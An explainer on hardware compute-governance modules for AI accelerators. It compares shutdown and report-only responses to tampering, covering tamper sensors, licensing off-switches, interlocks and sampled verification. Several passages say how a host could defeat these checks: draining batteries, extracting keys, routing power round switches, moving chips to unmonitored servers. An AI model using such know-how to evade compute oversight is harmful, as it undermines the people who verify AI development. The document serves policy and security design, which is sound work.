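# Shut Down or Report: How an AI Compute Governance Module Should Respond to Tampering

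## What is a compute governance module, and how can it respond to tampering?

A compute governance module is a sealed device that checks whether AI accelerators are used only as their owner has agreed. Accelerators are processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centres. The module monitors the accelerators, compares their use with a set of rules and signs a statement of the result. Its designers have to decide what it does when someone breaks its seal or the accelerators break a rule. It could stop the accelerators, or it could record the event, inform the other parties to the agreement and leave the accelerators running.

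Governing AI through its hardware appeals to policymakers because anyone can copy data and algorithms, while an accelerator is a physical object that few companies can make. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. They add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about accelerators need not affect much other computing.

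Proposals for international AI agreements differ on whether the hardware should include a kill switch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, and four include kill switches. Only two include both on-chip verification and kill switches.

### Why rivals might build the module together

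The host is the state or firm that owns and operates the accelerators, and the verifier is the party to whom the host must prove compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls them the Prover and the Verifier, and notes that under some agreements each state plays both roles at once. The hardest case is when the host and verifier are rival states and the accelerators are in the host's own data centres, where the host controls the building, the power and the cables.

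Ideally, a neutral inspector would examine everything and disclose only the verdict. A cloud provider might do this within one country. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with such access. Their proposal, flexHEG for short, uses a device as the inspector.

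Accelerators already contain security processors, so the states could in principle rely on the vendor's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this would last. Vendors design for commercial threats, which are milder than an attack by a state. They hurry products to market, and their customers are poorly placed to judge how secure a chip is. The processor might also contain a deliberate flaw. Observers have long speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards on purpose, and a weakness in a physical barrier could be harder to spot than one in a cipher. Inspecting the finished chip would not rule out such a flaw. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures and concludes that no single one protects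 well enough.

Designing the module jointly would address some of this, since each side would have to justify every choice to the other side's experts. States that cannot cooperate that closely could each supply a processor. Everything would then pass through both, and the device might lock down whenever their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as a way to build trust, but it would also commit the parties to stopping the accelerator after any mismatch, whether the cause was sabotage or a faulty part.

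### The guarantee processor and the secure enclosure

One of FlexHEG's two main parts, the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. It checks these against the rules and signs the result with a private key. This signed result is called an attestation. If three accelerators contribute to one training run, their guarantee processors can each count arithmetic operations, then add up the counts and attest only that the total stayed below the agreed limit. The verifier learns almost nothing else about the model.

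The secure enclosure is the physical barrier around the guarantee processor and, in most versions, the accelerator as well. Without it, the host could reset the counter, or extract the key and sign false statements. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider enclosures of any size from a single chip to a whole data centre. Large ones are quicker to design, but they hold more parts that can fail and need repair, and one successful break-in exposes more accelerators.

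A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of an intrusion that an inspection can find, much as seals and cameras do for nuclear material. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion, for instance through a conductive mesh in its walls, and immediately erases keys or disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne also describe a hybrid, which derives the secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that cutting the wall corrupts the key. The hybrid needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and faster to build.

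None of these mechanisms is ready to use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 governance mechanisms for feasibility and placed both flexHEG and hardware off-switches in the "requires R&D" tier, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne, however, mention an early flexHEG prototype that works from measurements of power use. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

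### What changes when the module sits outside the chip

Designers can build the module into the accelerator or attach it afterwards. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in modules would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmodified accelerators in frontier AI work. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the older generation would remain useful for another 2.7 to 3.9. A retrofitted module avoids most of this wait and depends less on the accelerator's manufacturer, which helps if the manufacturer belongs to one of the rivals. However, an attacker can more easily separate a retrofitted module from the accelerator.

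The module's position also limits how it can respond. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator, each checking for a valid licence, so that the chip fails without one. An external module cannot control the chip's circuits in this way. If it replaces the network card, it can block the traffic that large training runs depend on. If it only measures power, it can report what it finds but cannot stop anything itself.

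A device can sit even further out, on the cables at the edge of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that creates evidence of everything that enters or leaves, without needing a processor trusted by both sides. The device makes the results of hidden work inside the building hard to smuggle out, but it does not directly prevent that work, and it depends on separate physical monitoring of the site.

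### A broken seal and a broken rule

A module can respond to tampering or to a failed rule check, such as an expired licence. These events leave the module in very different conditions, but the literature often treats them together. Ansari's entry for hardware off-switches covers both licences that expire and fuses that blow after a physical intrusion. Petrie and Aarne set a single design requirement for false positives in tamper detection and rule checks.

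After a break-in, the parties can no longer trust anything the module signs, including a statement that all is well, because the intruder could have copied its key or altered its counters. They need another way to learn of the break-in. An inspector may find the damaged seal, or the verifier may notice that an expected signal is missing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that the parties investigate any accelerator that misses one. If the module is to act on its own, it has to finish before the intruder reaches the critical circuits.

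A module that reports a rule violation is still working. If a training run exceeds the agreed limit, for example, the guarantee processor can attest to which rule the run broke and when, and the verifier has good reason to believe it. The processor can also block the offending operation and let everything else continue, and it doesn't have to act before an intruder can stop it. The rule may still not capture what the parties cared about. Petrie and colleagues concede, for instance, that a chip cannot observe malicious intent.

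The flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues handles tampering and rule violations with different hardware. The tamper-detection circuit is self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, while the rules are in firmware that the agreed parties can update. An agreement could therefore set a drastic response to a broken seal and a mild one to a rule violation.

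A module may also be intact and have detected no violation, but be unable to verify anything, for example because its licence has expired or an update is overdue. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the accelerator if the host misses a regular firmware update, due perhaps every three months. A rule of "stop whenever checking fails" applies to these lapses as well as to attacks.

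### The possible responses

The responses run from a note in a log to the destruction of the accelerator.

| Response | Effect on the accelerator | What it takes to restore normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Keeps running; the module stores a record for later inspection | Nothing |
| Alarm | Keeps running; the agreed parties receive a warning | Nothing |
| Withhold attestation | Keeps running, but the host can no longer prove compliance | The module resumes signing |
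| Refuse one workload | Runs everything except the offending job | The host changes the job or obtains approval |
| Slow down | Runs at a fraction of its normal speed | A new licence or approval |
| Reversible halt | Stops | Permission from an authorised party |
| Erase keys | May still run, but the module cannot sign or decrypt | New keys, and a check that the module is sound |
| Permanent disablement | Never runs again | A replacement |

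A report-only response stays within the first two rows. Withholding attestation can be almost as mild, depending on whether the verifier treats a missing statement as a breach under the agreement. The severity of a slowdown depends on how much performance is cut. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a GPU with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its performance, which would effectively halt a large training run.

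Erasing keys is the hardest response to rank. Petrie and colleagues make it the standard reaction to tampering and treat permanent disablement as an optional addition. Erasing the signing key prevents forged attestations, but an accelerator does not need a signing key to train a model. Erasure stops training only if an erased key protects something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that this may not hold against a sophisticated adversary, who could unlock every device by obtaining the firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer.

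The responses in the four rows from withheld attestation to reversible halt all depend on a guarantee processor that still follows its rules. They suit violations well, but after a break-in the intruder may control that processor and could cancel any of them, unless they are enforced by something outside the enclosure, such as the building's power supply.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in its least harmful state. Which state is least harmful depends on what the system is meant to prevent. A fail-safe electric door lock opens when the power goes out so that people can escape, whereas a vault needs a lock that stays shut to keep thieves out.

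For a party that fears misuse, the safe state of an accelerator is off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this view. It requires the host to power off hardware if the treaty's oversight body finds that verification cannot give enough assurance, and inspectors or other approved means must keep confirming that the hardware stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat shutting down a whole facility as the last resort that remains reliable when monitoring leaves doubt. However, they assess only technical feasibility and set aside commercial and sovereignty concerns, the source of most objections to a shutdown.

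A party that depends on the accelerators sees the shutdown itself as the failure. If a host's hospitals or power grid relied on AI models in those data centres, an unexpected stop could cause the harm that the safeguard was meant to prevent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* asks how agreements between states that distrust each other can coexist with the continuous availability of AI systems already in use. "Fail-safe shutdown" is therefore best understood as an automatic stop after tampering, a violation or a loss of the ability to check compliance, whether or not stopping is safe.

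### Guarantees about the past and about the future

Petrie and Aarne argue that the choice of enclosure depends on what the host wants to promise. Tamper evidence is enough to verify how the host has used its accelerators, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. To guarantee how the host will use them in the future, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the keys.

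The argument distinguishes between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary wants to cheat while appearing to comply, so it must avoid leaving traces that inspectors will find. An overt adversary has decided to break the agreement openly and has no reason to care about traces. Seals can help verify that a set of accelerators trained no forbidden model last year. If the seals are intact, the verifier can rely on the attestations; if some are broken, it discards the attestations from those devices and decides what the broken seals imply. An intact seal today doesn't support the claim that the same accelerators will train no forbidden model next year, because the host could renounce the agreement tomorrow and cut every enclosure open.

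This explains why the flexHEG proposal calls for permanent disablement and not just a halt. An intruder who controls the module could lift a reversible halt. This reasoning applies only when the seal is broken. An intact module can enforce a commitment about future use by refusing each forbidden workload, so the argument doesn't justify destroying an accelerator over a rule violation.

Tamper evidence also protects better against evasion of licensing rules than against model theft. To escape a licensing rule, the host might have to modify thousands or even millions of accelerators, which inspectors would probably notice. But a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and the theft would be complete before anyone found the broken seal.

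A tamper response also cannot provide certainty. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim for tamper-evident assurance, like that provided by the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear material, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Even a perfect enclosure would restrict only the accelerators inside it, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing new chips without the module.

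## How would an automatic shutdown work?

An automatic shutdown needs a sensor, a circuit that decides whether to shut down, and a mechanism that stops the accelerator. After a break-in, all three have to work before the intruder reaches the parts being protected. When the host's permission expires, the accelerator stops because an expected message has not arrived, and there is no intrusion to detect. Engineers have built tamper sensors for decades, mostly for small cryptographic devices. For AI accelerators, shutdown by expired permission is mainly a proposal.

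### Sensing a break-in

A common tamper sensor is a thin conductive track that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A circuit measures the track's capacitance, or the resistance of a mesh of such tracks. A drill that breaks a track changes the reading, and the circuit treats any reading outside the normal range as an intrusion.

Radio sensing covers the space inside the enclosure's walls. A transmitter in the enclosure sends a signal, and a receiver records how it arrives after reflecting off everything inside. An object that enters or moves changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests of one prototype used only metallic probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect other tools. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) combines radio sensing with a panel that can change how it reflects radio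 waves.

*Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* observes that each type of sensor detects a particular kind of attack. A device that must withstand attacks by a state therefore needs several types. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, laser light, voltage disturbances, temperature and the rate of temperature change. They suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling a single component. However, any one faulty sensor can then trigger the response too.

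The decision after a break-in is simple because the tamper circuit only compares readings with fixed limits and acts if one falls outside them. Rule checks need more judgement. To guard against faulty parts in these checks, Petrie and Aarne suggest having three guarantee processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions and decide what to do by majority vote. One broken processor would then not stop the accelerator, though it might in a design with only two. They caution that extra processors may also make it more likely that a single compromised one sabotages the chip's operation.

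Accelerators are harder to seal than the devices that tamper sensors usually protect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) singles out cooling and the fast links between chips, because both have to cross the enclosure wall. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne propose filling the vents with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight line into the enclosure, while a radio sensor monitors the foam's exact shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would have to cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne report no tests of either design.

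At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build such an enclosure for AI hardware, using sensor layers and conductive tracks. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes the product as preventing even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but this is the company's description of its own product. For TamperSec, Cankaya and colleagues cite the company's website, under the name J. Happel, rather than test results.

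### Why milliseconds and seconds protect different things

The host controls the building's electricity, so it could switch off a sensor that ran only on external power. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose a battery, inside or outside the enclosure, to keep the sensors working. The designers must then decide whether the device should treat a dying battery as tampering. If it does, poor maintenance could destroy the accelerator, but if it doesn't, an intruder can wait for the sensors to lose power.

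The alternative to a battery is the hybrid enclosure, which gets its key from its own physical properties using a physically unclonable function (PUF). Manufacturing leaves small random differences in every component, and a PUF measures them and turns them into a secret key. In an enclosure, it could measure the electrical properties of the mesh in the wall. The device derives the key afresh instead of storing it, and uses it to decrypt the data it needs. If someone cuts the mesh, the decryption fails.

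This takes seconds, which does not matter for a device that is switched off. If an attacker steals one in transit and opens it in a laboratory, the key is not in memory and the device can no longer recreate it. A running device, however, has already derived its key and is using it. An intruder who gets through the wall could try to read the key or the decrypted data before the next measurement of the mesh. A sensor therefore has to trigger the erasure of both within milliseconds.

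Permanent disablement must be just as fast, because an intruder who wants to keep the accelerator will try to reach the disabling circuit first. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest pairing a PUF with active sensors and arranging the sensitive wires so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

### Destroying the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator permanently. The simplest uses large capacitors that charge during normal operation. To disable the chip, they discharge through its critical parts at a voltage that destroys them. This method needs only modest additional circuitry and no change to the accelerator's main die, so Petrie and Aarne consider it a good option for retrofitting. However, the capacitors lose their charge when the device is unpowered, so a host could wait for them to drain unless a battery keeps them charged.

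Antifuses can disable a chip from the inside. An antifuse is the reverse of an ordinary fuse: it starts disconnected and connects permanently when it receives a high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and make the chip work only if a certain pattern of them is connected. A tamper signal would then connect many of them at once and ruin the pattern. Petrie and Aarne call this highly effective, but the antifuses have to be part of the original chip design.

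They describe the remaining option, a reactive material called nanothermite, as more experimental. A small electrical pulse would ignite a layer of it on the chip's surface, and the heat would destroy the circuits beneath.

In a security conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Florentine F (2025) reported testing a cruder version of this idea by using small commercial explosives on an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Of eight set-ups, four clearly destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or gave an unclear result. The outcome depended largely on where the explosives were placed.

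| Means | Can designers retrofit it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor discharge | Yes | Design proposal |
| Antifuses | No, they must be in the chip design | Established component, but proposed here for a new use |
| Nanothermite | Unclear; it has to sit on the chip's surface | Experimental |
| Small explosive | Yes, in a modified heatsink or backing | Eight trials on one older GPU model, with mixed results |

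The trials tested only the last step of an automatic shutdown, because the operators set off the explosives themselves instead of relying on a tamper sensor. Florentine F describes the approach as suitable for immediate deployment, but leaves for future work the integration with tamper detection and a casing that people could handle and ship without a licence. A host would also need permits to store the devices and would have to accept explosives in its data centre.

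Progress has been slower than some proponents hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes of chips with built-in guarantees by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still placed such hardware in the "requires R&D" tier. Neither the tests on the P100 nor TamperSec's description of its enclosures demonstrates the whole process, from a cut in the enclosure wall to an inoperable accelerator.

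### What certified hardware shows

The best evidence that tamper response works comes from cryptographic modules, small devices that banks and governments use to protect secret keys. The US government's security standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The highest requires a protective envelope that detects attempts to get in from any direction and immediately erases the keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, had a level 4 rating. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM coprocessor.

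A certificate shows that a particular device passed a laboratory's tests against a published list of requirements. It is good evidence that a compact module can detect many kinds of intrusion and erase its keys in time. It is much weaker evidence that the module would withstand a state, which could spend years on a single design, buy many copies to practise on and develop methods the laboratory has never seen. Petrie and Aarne consider it unclear how well these devices would resist state-backed attackers.

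Accelerators also give off far more heat than the certified devices and need much faster connections, so engineers would have to adapt the enclosure and test it again. The standard requires erasing keys, not destroying a processor, so certification is not evidence that a capacitor discharge would reliably destroy an accelerator.

Secrecy makes the evidence harder to use. Manufacturers publish little about their tamper defences, probably because, as Petrie and Aarne note, hardware security often depends on the attacker not knowing the design. Rival states building a module together cannot rely on secrecy. Each side would demand the full design to look for hidden flaws, and its engineers would then know exactly what they had to defeat.

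### Stopping when permission lapses

A dead man's switch stops a machine when its operator stops keeping it running. The equivalent in an accelerator is a circuit that lets the chip work only while it keeps receiving new permission. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a security module of this kind, which would block a chip that lacked up-to-date firmware or, where one applies, a current operating licence.

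According to Petrie, a chip that needs permission to keep running is preferable to one with a remote off-switch. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet, but a chip that needs permission stops in those conditions.

In Petrie's embedded off-switch, thousands of small security blocks spread across the accelerator each run the same procedure:

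1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip passes it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that particular nonce and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is wired permanently into its circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
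5. Each operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

Each block does a small job, such as adding numbers or routing data. If some blocks stop, the whole computation gives wrong results. An attacker therefore has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

The nonce prevents the host from reusing an old licence. If a million chips each have 10,000 blocks, and each block uses two licences a day, the chips will use about 3.6 × 10¹³ licences in five years. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is roughly 1 in 10²⁵.

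This design avoids several weaknesses of the enclosure. The chip stores only a public key, so an intruder has no secret to extract. It needs no battery, because cutting the power resets the allowance to zero. But because of this reset, every restart requires new licences, so a data centre recovering from a power cut could not resume work until the authoriser responded.

The switch is also slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which gives the parties time to restore a broken connection. If the authoriser refuses to renew, the accelerator keeps running until it uses up its remaining allowance. A delay of days may be acceptable for interrupting a training run that takes months, but a shutdown that slow would not stop someone from stealing a model.

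### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 to describe a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about 0.5% to the transistor count. They would add the same share of area only if they were as densely packed as the rest of the chip. The estimate also leaves out the circuits that carry nonces and licences to and from the blocks. Even if the true figure were several times higher, space would not be the main obstacle. Petrie expects more difficulty from fitting thousands of blocks into the chip's physical layout and from the risk that a flaw in the blocks would stop legitimate work.

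An owner who keeps a data centre disconnected for security may also object to any regular outgoing message whose contents look random, even a small one. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which at 16 bytes each is enough for several hundred blocks. Covering 10,000 blocks would take about 160 kilobytes, which is still trivial for a network.

Petrie's main threat model is a well-funded group outside government, perhaps with a budget of $1 billion, that secretly tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. The more "ambitious" threat model is a state that openly attacks the chips it holds. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chip, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. To reduce the risk, Petrie proposes mixing several types of block on one chip, including a type that uses no cryptography and would serve as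 a backup for the others. Petrie estimates that this type would withstand guessing for only about a year once five years of licences had revealed half of its secret bits.

Ansari compares the embedded blocks with flexHEG's enclosed guarantee processor. The blocks are highly redundant but are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary around them. The guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure. For rival states, the more practical difference is that only the chip's designer can add the blocks, and that company may belong to one of them.

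### Offline licensing

Researchers at the policy institute RAND proposed a simpler licensing scheme in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues describe its three parts. A licence permits a certain amount of work, a meter measures how much the chip has done, and a "throttling action" limits the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or clock cycles. In an earlier design, Petrie favours clock cycles because they are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for the amount of training.

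That earlier design numbers each licence to stop the host from reusing it, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it accepted. A device identifier ties each licence to one chip. The design therefore needs memory that the host cannot alter and that keeps these values when the power is off. Embedded blocks avoid most of this need by generating a new nonce each time.

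According to O'Gara and colleagues, the throttling action could remove a capability entirely or only reduce it, and it could apply to one function and leave others alone. For example, a limit on memory transfers would slow work that moves a lot of data while the chip's arithmetic ran at full speed. If a chip fell back to 1% of its normal speed, a one-day job would take more than three months, but a service that needs few calculations might still be usable.

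Parts of the scheme already exist in commercial products. Secure Boot prevents a device from starting with firmware that lacks a valid signature. Intel On Demand lets customers buy licences that unlock functions on a processor they already own. Ansari, citing RAND, says that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, and that designers could add logic to cap all three according to a licence. However, Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary.

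A fixed cap could also trigger a shutdown. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose hardware that shuts down a large cluster once it exceeds an agreed threshold. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

### What a module outside the chip can stop

A module outside the accelerator cannot reach its internal circuits, but it can cut off something the accelerator needs, such as data, keys or electricity.

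Petrie and Aarne propose controlling data with an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. If the interlock blocks that path, the accelerator soon has nothing to work on. The interlock's designers don't need to know how the accelerator works internally, which is useful when its manufacturer is unwilling to share details. But the interlock must handle all the incoming traffic fast enough not to slow the accelerator down.

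Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work it would take to encrypt all the traffic on different connections of an H100. They assume about 75 operations per byte and a chip that can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Multiplying each connection's speed by 75 and dividing by the chip's capacity gives the following shares:

| Connection | Approximate speed | Encryption work as a share of the chip's capacity |
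|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink, between nearby accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

The network connection is the easiest to encrypt and also the easiest to retrofit, since network cards are replaceable. Amazon already installs its own in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. A module there could separate the servers from one another, but accelerators that share a server or a rack could still work together over NVLink. An NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs this way, enough to run large models and train smaller ones. To separate those GPUs too, the interlock would have to sit on NVLink and handle about seven times as much data as on the network connection.

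Encryption keys can stop work more selectively. In one protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, the host declares in advance which accelerators will communicate. Each guarantee processor asks an external governance system for permission, creates a temporary key for the data it will send and shares that key only with the approved recipients. Other accelerators could not read the data. The parties could use this protocol to limit the size of a cluster without affecting smaller jobs. The protocol uses one key per sender to save effort, so an attacker who compromises one recipient can read or fake messages from every sender that shares a key with it.

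Keys can also protect a particular model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that receive encrypted data, decrypt it only inside the chip and encrypt it again before it leaves. Whoever controls the keys to a model encrypted this way can prevent an accelerator from running it. The verifier has no such control over a model that the host has stored unencrypted or trains from scratch.

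Cutting the power would stop every workload, and a switch on the supply line wouldn't have to depend on the guarantee processor. But Petrie and Aarne focus mainly on measuring power. A switch in the host's own building would also need its own protection, because the host's electricians could run a cable around it.

The other external controls share this weakness. A host that no longer cares about being caught could move the accelerators from the monitored servers to ordinary ones, with standard network cards and an unrestricted power supply. To prevent that, the module's enclosure must also contain the accelerator and disable it when someone tries to remove it.

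## How would a report-only module work?

A report-only module does not need the capacitors, licences and interlocks that stop an accelerator. It still needs sensors, and its records must leave a building that the host controls and reach people who can authenticate them.

### From the event to the finding

Suppose someone in the host's data centre drills into a sealed enclosure and a tamper sensor detects the hole. The module records the reading and the time, signs the record with its private key and sends it. It can safely erase the key only after sending the record. If the intruder stops the message, or the module erases the key too early, no alarm arrives and the verifier has to infer the break-in from the absence of messages.

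A good record also shows whether anyone has removed other records. The module can number its records and include in each one a hash of the record before it. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. If the host deletes a record, the numbering has a gap, and the hash in the next record doesn't match the record that now comes before it.

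A signature proves which device sent a reading, but not that the reading is true. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) describes sensors that answer each request with a signed reading and at the same time send evidence of it to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Everyone can see when evidence is missing. An altered sensor could still sign false readings that pass every cryptographic check, so the scheme works only if the sensor is tamper-evident.

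The message then has to cross the host's network, where the host can block it but cannot forge it without the key. The host will also worry about what else the message carries, since a rival helped to build the module. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes safeguards that make it hard for monitoring devices to send data to the verifier, and for the verifier to message many devices at once, since such a broadcast could help a saboteur. A report-only module fits these limits better than a licensing scheme does, because its messages can be short and standardised and it needs few instructions from outside.

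An alarm only shows the verifier where to look, so inspectors still have to visit, identify the module, examine the wall and check the accelerator behind it. They also need to examine modules that raised no alarm, in case an intruder defeated the sensors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors pick a random sample of chips by their identifiers and arrive at short notice, which leaves less time for a cover-up. O'Gara and colleagues caution that such inspections can only be so thorough.

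In the last step, people have to determine what happened. A spy or a careless technician may have made the hole, and it can be hard to tell a malfunction from deliberate tampering. The accelerator keeps running until the parties reach a finding and agree on a response.

### Turning silence into evidence

A report-only module would send a signed "all OK" signal on a fixed schedule, so that a missed signal serves as a warning. If it sent messages only when something was wrong, silence could mean either that all is well or that the host has cut the cable. Each signal must include a counter or a fresh nonce so that the host cannot replay old ones after breaking the module open.

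The signal works even if the tamper response destroys the module's ability to communicate. A module that has erased its signing key can't produce the next message, so the verifier learns of the break-in when that message doesn't arrive. The delay depends on the reporting schedule. If the module reports hourly and the verifier investigates after three misses in a row, the warning comes two to three hours after the break-in.

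Honest hosts will have silent modules too. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would then have

200,000 × 24 / 50,000 = 96 failures a day.

If each failure also stopped a module from reporting, the verifier would have nearly a hundred cases to explain every day even if no one cheated. Waiting for several missed reports filters out brief network faults, but not broken hardware.

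If the host cuts the link, the module can store its records and send them later, and the counter will show whether any are missing. Meanwhile, the accelerators can keep running, and the verifier cannot tell whether the host is following the rules. If the host cuts the power, the accelerators stop, but the sensors in an enclosure without a battery stop working too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they switch on and off, and that inspectors ask the host to explain each period without power. They also suggest that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras, which could show whether anyone touched the hardware during such a period.

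A covert cheat therefore has to keep the signals coming, while an overt one can ignore the verifier's questions.

### Taps, hashes and random challenges

Monitoring equipment can also report on accelerators without sealing each one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes such a system for rival states. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya assumes that full protection against tampering by a state is unlikely soon, so the system relies on guards, cameras and inspections, with seals as an extra layer.

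The system first collects evidence that the verifier cannot read, and evaluates a small part of it later:

1. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of accelerators. They calculate a hash for each batch and sign it.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the host the same signal that the verifier receives, so the host can confirm that it contains nothing but correct hashes.
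3. The host keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each stretch of data was.
4. The verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the data behind them.
5. The host feeds the data into an isolated evaluation environment inside its own facility. The environment contains at least three separate computers. The host trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
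6. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and compares the results. It then checks whether the work followed the agreed rules.
7. If the computers agree, the environment releases a short verdict to both sides.

The hashes prevent the host from inventing a new history after the verifier issues a challenge. The host can lie in its list, but it does not know in advance which entries the verifier will check. The verifier would notice if the hashes stopped arriving, so an attacker who disables the taps also has to forge hashes that will pass later challenges. Cankaya suggests that the taps also sign running summaries of what they have sent, to expose a host that drops hashes on the way.

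The check can fail in three ways. If the host cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the host may have misdescribed the work, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers disagree with one another, the environment releases no verdict. Cankaya calls for an investigation in the last two cases but leaves the procedure undefined because it is partly a political matter. The design therefore gives far more detail on gathering evidence than on responding to it.

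In normal operation, the verifier learns only that a sample passed. If a sample fails, the verdict could identify the suspicious data by its hashes without revealing its contents. But a malicious verifier could make its computer disagree on purpose, and each such fault would leak one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

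Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya starts from a published measurement of 803 seconds per proof on one GPU, for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long.

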